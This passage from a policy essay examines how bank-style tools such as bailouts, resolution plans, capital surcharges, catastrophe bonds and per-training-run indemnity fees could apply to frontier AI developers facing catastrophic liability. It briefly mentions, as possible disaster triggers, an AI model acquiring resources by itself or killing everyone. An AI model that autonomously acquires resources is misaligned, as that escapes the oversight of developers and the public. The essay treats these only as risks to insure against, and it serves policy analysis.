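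An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, makes a more extreme version of the argument. Developers could earn trillions from AI that automates the whole economy, but if the same AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold them liable. The expert thinks this encourages companies to rush and to spend too little on safety. The managers would die too, which should deter them more than any lawsuit, but it may not slow them down if each believes a less careful rival would otherwise build the AI first.

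An expected rescue can also speed up the AI race, because cheaper borrowing lets developers and their data-centre partners buy more chips. Rivals without that protection then have to spend more or fall behind. The faster race might matter more for safety than the small change in what owners would lose after an accident.

### Three kinds of developer

Neither limited liability nor a rescue is likely to reduce losses much for the owners of Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta, unless the accident costs trillions of dollars or the company has put its AI business into a separate subsidiary. The most plausible protection is emergency help that the government never charges for, but BP's experience suggests that the government would probably bill a solvent company.

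OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to judge, partly because they have changed so fast. In 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, Trout thought that a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception because it might raise more money. Anthropic now has more than $120 billion in hand. But a catastrophe that killed thousands of people could destroy most of its $1.4 trillion target valuation before a court awarded any damages. Insurance would not cover the shortfall. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that perhaps even the insurance industry "in the aggregate" could not cover a catastrophic AI incident.

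The chance of a rescue for either company is too high to ignore, but the shareholders probably wouldn't keep much. If *q* is at most 50 percent and *k* at most 0.2, which seems generous after TEPCO and Continental Illinois, the equivalent cap is at least 90 percent of the company's value, and the expected rescue makes a precaution at most a tenth less valuable to the owners. These limits are guesses, and a retroactive liability cap like the airlines' would make them wrong. Lenders to OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-centre partners have better reason to hope for protection, although bond prices don't yet show whether they expect it.

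Smaller developers have the lowest de facto cap on their losses, and it has little to do with rescues. When Trout wrote, the French developer Mistral was worth about $6 billion and had annual revenue of around $30 million. If a company of that size caused $20 billion of damage, its owners could lose at most $6 billion, and the victims or taxpayers would bear the other $14 billion. Halving a 1 percent risk of such damage would be worth $100 million to society but only $30 million to the owners. France might want to save Mistral as a national champion, but most small developers could expect no more help than the railway at Lac-Mégantic got.

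## Which bank reforms would work for AI developers?

Most bank reforms deal with debt, by limiting how much a bank can borrow and deciding which of its lenders lose money first. Frontier AI developers have borrowed fairly little themselves, and the failure that would hurt the most people might begin with an accident instead of a bad loan. Rules copied unchanged from banking would therefore miss much of the problem. Some can be adapted, though, and the most useful is probably resolution, the procedure for closing a bank while its essential services continue.

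### Keeping the models running

To keep a failed AI developer's service running while the developer's owners and lenders took the losses, a new operator would need the model weights (the numbers learned in training), enough computing capacity, some of the staff and the customers' accounts.

A model's weights are easy to move but hard to protect. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* says the law protects them mainly as trade secrets, if at all. A trade secret is worth much less once it leaks. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), writing for bankruptcy lawyers, say that buyers need to check a model's design, where its data came from and who owns the infrastructure. A resolution plan could let bidders test the model on the developer's servers and give the weights only to the winner. It would also need to set aside money for the security team, which a company short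 of cash might otherwise cut.

A useful living will would show which contracts a developer needs to serve its existing customers and which it needs only for its next model. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion a month on computing, its main expense, including $1.5 billion to serve customers who pay $2 billion. If a new owner paused the training of new models, the service could pay for itself. If serving customers cost $3 billion, the government would probably have to cover the shortfall of $1 billion a month.

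Ordinary American bankruptcy already offers much of this. It stops creditors from seizing assets, lets the company take on new loans that rank ahead of old debts, and lets it transfer or abandon many of its contracts. In 2009 General Motors used it to sell its main business to a new government-funded company in under six weeks. The old shareholders got nothing and the factories kept running. But many people with existing accident claims had to seek payment from what was left of the old company, and people harmed by an AI developer might have to do the same.

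A bankruptcy court mainly considers what creditors will receive, but the highest bidder for a dangerous model may not be the safest owner. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a proposal from the American think tank New Consensus, warns of a fire sale to foreign adversaries or domestic monopolists. An AI resolution law would need to let the government reject a buyer on security grounds and pay to keep the service running in the meantime. Dodd-Frank's special procedure doesn't help because it applies only to financial companies. Regulators are also becoming more reluctant to extend the strictest rules beyond banks. In March 2026, the council that can designate other financial firms as systemically important voted to make such designations harder, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks to Make It Harder to Label Non-Banks ‘Too-Big-To-Fail’* (2026).

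If regulators switched off the newest model after an accident, the developer would have to move customers to an older model or to a competitor to keep them served. A plan that assumed the newest model would stay available would therefore fail when people most needed it.

Resolution also works best when companies fail one at a time. Zhang (2026) points out that nobody seemed to use living wills or orderly liquidation in the panic of March 2023, and argues that Congress designed them for a single firm in trouble, not for a system-wide panic. If every AI developer ran out of money at the same time, a plan to sell one to another would be of little use.

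### What a surcharge would measure

An AI developer that had raised nearly all its money by selling shares would easily meet a bank-style capital surcharge. Other companies often do the borrowing. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) describes an $8 billion data centre with Anthropic as its customer. Two other companies are building it with finance from J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs, and Google, which both invests in Anthropic and sells to it, guarantees the deal. A regulator who looked only at Anthropic's debts would miss most of the people who would lose money if Anthropic stopped paying.

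Capital also has different effects in the two industries. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, so more capital directly makes failure less likely. An extra $20 billion in an AI developer's account gives the owners more to lose and the victims more to collect, but it does not make the developer's model any safer. The extra capital is worthwhile only if the developer keeps it in something like government bonds, because chips and data centres might lose much of their value in the same disaster.

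The regulator would need separate scores for the harm a developer's insolvency would do and the harm its models could do. The first might count customers who couldn't switch within a month and the debts that depend on the developer's payments. The second would depend on what the models can do, which systems they can reach and how well the developer guards the models. A small company with a model that could help design a virus might score close to zero on the first and very high on the second. If the regulator averaged the two, as the Basel method averages its five categories, the company might escape the surcharge.

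Existing definitions are much cruder. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), treats a company as systemically important if it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, data centres, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics. This definition is workable for a tax, but it would include a maker of warehouse robots and leave out a start-up with a dangerous model and no sales.

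Measures also go out of date, which is one of the Financial Services Forum's complaints about the American bank surcharge. A fixed computing threshold for AI would probably become too lax, since developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computing. Sanders's bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations but would require the Treasury to adjust it every year.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* adapts the idea more promisingly by requiring safeguards instead of capital. It proposes measuring the computing power at risk, the hours testers have spent trying to make a model misbehave, and how robustly the model follows its intended aims. Developers whose capabilities grew faster would have to apply stronger controls to the models they use internally. Unlike capital, these controls could prevent an accident. But counting hours would give careless testing the same credit as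 careful testing. AI developers could learn to satisfy a safety formula without becoming safer, just as the American banks approved for rescue money in 2008 satisfied their capital ratios without becoming safer.

### Bonds that pay after a disaster

A developer could issue bail-in bonds that convert into shares if its models did more than, say, $10 billion of damage. The conversion would reduce the developer's debts, but it would not produce any cash for the victims, because the developer would have spent the bondholders' money years earlier. The bondholders' new shares might also be worth little, since the company would have just caused a disaster.

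Catastrophe bonds, which insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes, raise money for a disaster before it happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a disaster of a defined kind happens, the money helps pay for the damage. If none happens before the bond expires, the investors get their money back.

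Investors would want a high fee because nobody knows the odds of a disaster. The article assumes that they would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year on average and would ask for 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article estimates that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which would cover at most 1 percent of the damage from a $500 billion disaster. At the same prices, $20 billion of cover would cost $2 billion to $2.8 billion a year.

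The contract also has to define a disaster. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model acquiring more than a certain amount of resources by itself, would allow quick payment, but the event has to reliably indicate a catastrophe. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry passed a certain total. Nobody would then have to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers would share the cost of losses caused by careless ones. AI Frontiers suggests combining methods, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability. Investors will read the definition closely, as the holders of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds did.

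A more basic difference from a bail-in is the order of losses. A bank's shareholders should lose their money before its bondholders do, but investors in a catastrophe bond may lose theirs before the developer's owners do. If a developer worth $200 billion did $30 billion of damage and had $5 billion of catastrophe bonds, its owners would lose $25 billion instead of $30 billion. To copy a bail-in, the bond would have to pay only after the developer's $200 billion was gone. Victims would then get all the benefit, and the owners would have no financial reason to buy the cover, so the government would have to require it.

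The bonds could still encourage care if safer developers paid lower fees. AI Frontiers proposes an independent index of each developer's safety practices, built on the work of evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. It also says that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the danger is greater than developers assume. But investors might also refuse because they can't judge the danger, or because they already own AI shares that would crash at the same time as the bonds.

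### A fee for every training run

If the government is likely to pay after an AI disaster anyway, it could charge developers in advance. American banks already pay risk-based fees for deposit insurance, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes. In 2024, Trout proposed a mandatory indemnity programme for AI disasters too large for private insurers. The government would cover the losses, and a developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model above a certain size.

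A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the chance of each disaster in a regular, perhaps annual, survey. If the agency estimated the harm at $500 billion and the experts estimated the chance at 0.1 percent for a model of a given size, the fee for that disaster would be $500 million. Trout measures size by "effective compute", the number of computing operations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer uses them.

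Experts might answer carelessly or dishonestly, and the agency can't wait for a catastrophe to find out who was right. Trout would therefore pay them using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted. Suppose 30 percent of the experts say that the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 percent, but the group's typical prediction was 20 percent. That answer scores the logarithm of 0.3/0.2, or about 0.41, while the opposite answer scores the logarithm of 0.7/0.8, or about −0.13. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so an honest answer usually has the highest expected score, provided that most of the other experts are honest too.

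Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests making the rewards large enough to outweigh that incentive, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Under the second option, developers would still have a reason to overstate the risks of their competitors' models. To keep the survey honest, most respondents would have to be independent experts, and the government would fine collusion and reward people who reported it. It may be hard to find enough experts who know the newest models well and have no job, grant or shares connected with a developer.

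The method also rewards a particular kind of agreement, so if all the experts share a mistaken belief, the survey won't correct it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

A fee based only on computing would give developers no reason to take other precautions, since they could reduce it only by training smaller models. Trout criticises the old federal nuclear scheme for the same fault. It charged each plant according to its power output, which gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen a reactor. To reward precautions, the survey would have to distinguish between them, but outsiders can't easily observe them. Developers would also pay a fee at training before anyone knows how widely they will release the model or whether somebody will steal it.

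Trout recommends spending some of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would get $25 million in total, while one that received $5 million from a single developer would get nothing extra. This is a sensible way to pay for research that helps everyone, but money spent on research isn't available for victims. Taxpayers would still bear the cost of a disaster, and if humanity went extinct there would be nobody to pay. Trout accepts that the fee can also be seen as a tax on dangerous activity.

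### Should the government write the guarantee down?

Trout's 2025 article argues that an open, limited government promise can reduce charity hazard even if the government prices it badly. If the government agrees to cover losses above a certain amount, insurers may be willing to cover losses below it. Companies then carry more of the risk than they would if everyone waited for a rescue.

Terrorism insurance is the main example apart from nuclear power. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they quickly excluded terrorism or raised their prices. For Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Congress responded with a programme under which the government shares insurers' losses from a large attack. The programme charges nothing in advance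 and collects an essentially flat charge afterwards.

The programme achieved one of Congress's aims, since more companies bought private cover. But Trout cites a study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky that compared it with similar programmes in other rich countries and found signs of moral hazard among American insurers, as one would expect from a guarantee with no price attached to risk. We can also learn little about prevention from the example, because the owner of an office tower doesn't cause a terrorist attack and can do only so much to stop one, whereas an AI developer decides how to build and test its own model.

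Insurers may be withdrawing from AI risks as they did from terrorism risks after the September 2001 attacks, though this time without a disaster. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that American state regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover. One faulty model could also cause losses at thousands of companies at once, so spreading risk over many customers wouldn't work as it usually does. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop, like the nuclear scheme, for losses that private insurers can't absorb. It also proposes licensed organisations to check companies' safety practices and a database of AI incidents, so that insurers could price the lower layers properly.

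CSIS is mainly worried that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. A backstop designed to prevent that could easily be too generous to developers. It also might not replace the unwritten promise of a bailout. The published limit on deposit insurance did not stop the government from protecting every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank.

If a liability cap came with the backstop, owners could benefit from both the cap and a later rescue, even if politicians had voted for the cap to make bailouts unnecessary. Suppose the developer worth $200 billion does $500 billion of damage, and a law caps what it owes at $50 billion. It also loses customers worth $100 billion, so its owners lose $150 billion in total, instead of the full $200 billion they would lose without the cap. If there is a 50 percent chance that the government then restores 40 percent of this loss through cheap loans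 and contracts, the owners' expected loss falls to $120 billion. The cap saves them $50 billion, and the possible rescue saves them another $30 billion on average.

An explicit promise also removes the doubt that leads lenders to watch a borrower. A lender who sees a 25 percent chance of a rescue still has good reason to watch, while one with a written guarantee has almost none. This is a strong argument against guaranteeing a developer's debts, but a weaker one against guaranteeing payment to its victims, most of whom never chose to take the risk. The government could promise to pay victims up to a stated amount, charge developers for the promise and recover what it could from the company responsible. This would make a rescue less tempting, because victims could be paid even if the company failed.

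### Refusing a rescue or taking the company over

Ramzanali, like the Democrats behind the no-bailout resolution, wants Congress to refuse to rescue AI companies or the financial firms that lose money with them, but also says that if the government gives relief, the public should get something in return, such as shares. Planning for that possibility is realistic. Sherer recalls that in 2008 the government gave distressed companies extremely favourable terms with little public input. Terms that Congress sets in a calm year would probably be stricter.

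A no-bailout rule can also leave other sources of bailout money available. Sanders's bill would give a public fund half the shares of each large AI company and forbid the fund from spending money to rescue any of them. Congress could still use other money, and it would be deciding whether to rescue companies that the public half owned.

The alternative is public ownership after a failure. In an August 2026 article, Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose splitting OpenAI and Anthropic in two after a government takeover. Congress would supervise national laboratories that did the research and product work, while other public bodies would run the computing like a water or electricity utility.

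This plan is more credible than a bare promise to refuse help, because a government that can keep the models running without the shareholders can let the shareholders lose their money. But the article also calls the companies "too valuable to let die", which lenders might take as a sign that they would be protected. If a national laboratory kept paying for all the data centres that OpenAI had promised to rent, it would rescue the companies that built them and the banks that lent to those companies, without giving OpenAI's own investors any money.

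Ramzanali's plan for the data centres avoids this. Public laboratories would buy them cheaply after their owners had failed, trying not to push up the price, and run them as a public cloud. Lenders would still bear their losses. New Consensus similarly wants the government to pay only for physical assets and proven intellectual property, not expected growth. It would fund the takeover with levies on the industry, which may be hard to collect if other firms are also running out of money.

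Schneier would also set researchers' pay at civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. If many did, the government's models would soon fall behind the frontier. That might be acceptable for a laboratory serving hospitals and universities, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that had taken over the company to stay ahead of China.

Public ownership after an accident would also give the state control of the model that caused it, and the same conflict of interest that Japan has as TEPCO's main owner. A temporary takeover with a fixed end date would limit this conflict. Banking offers a precedent for temporary ownership, as the FDIC had sold all its shares in Continental Illinois by 1991.
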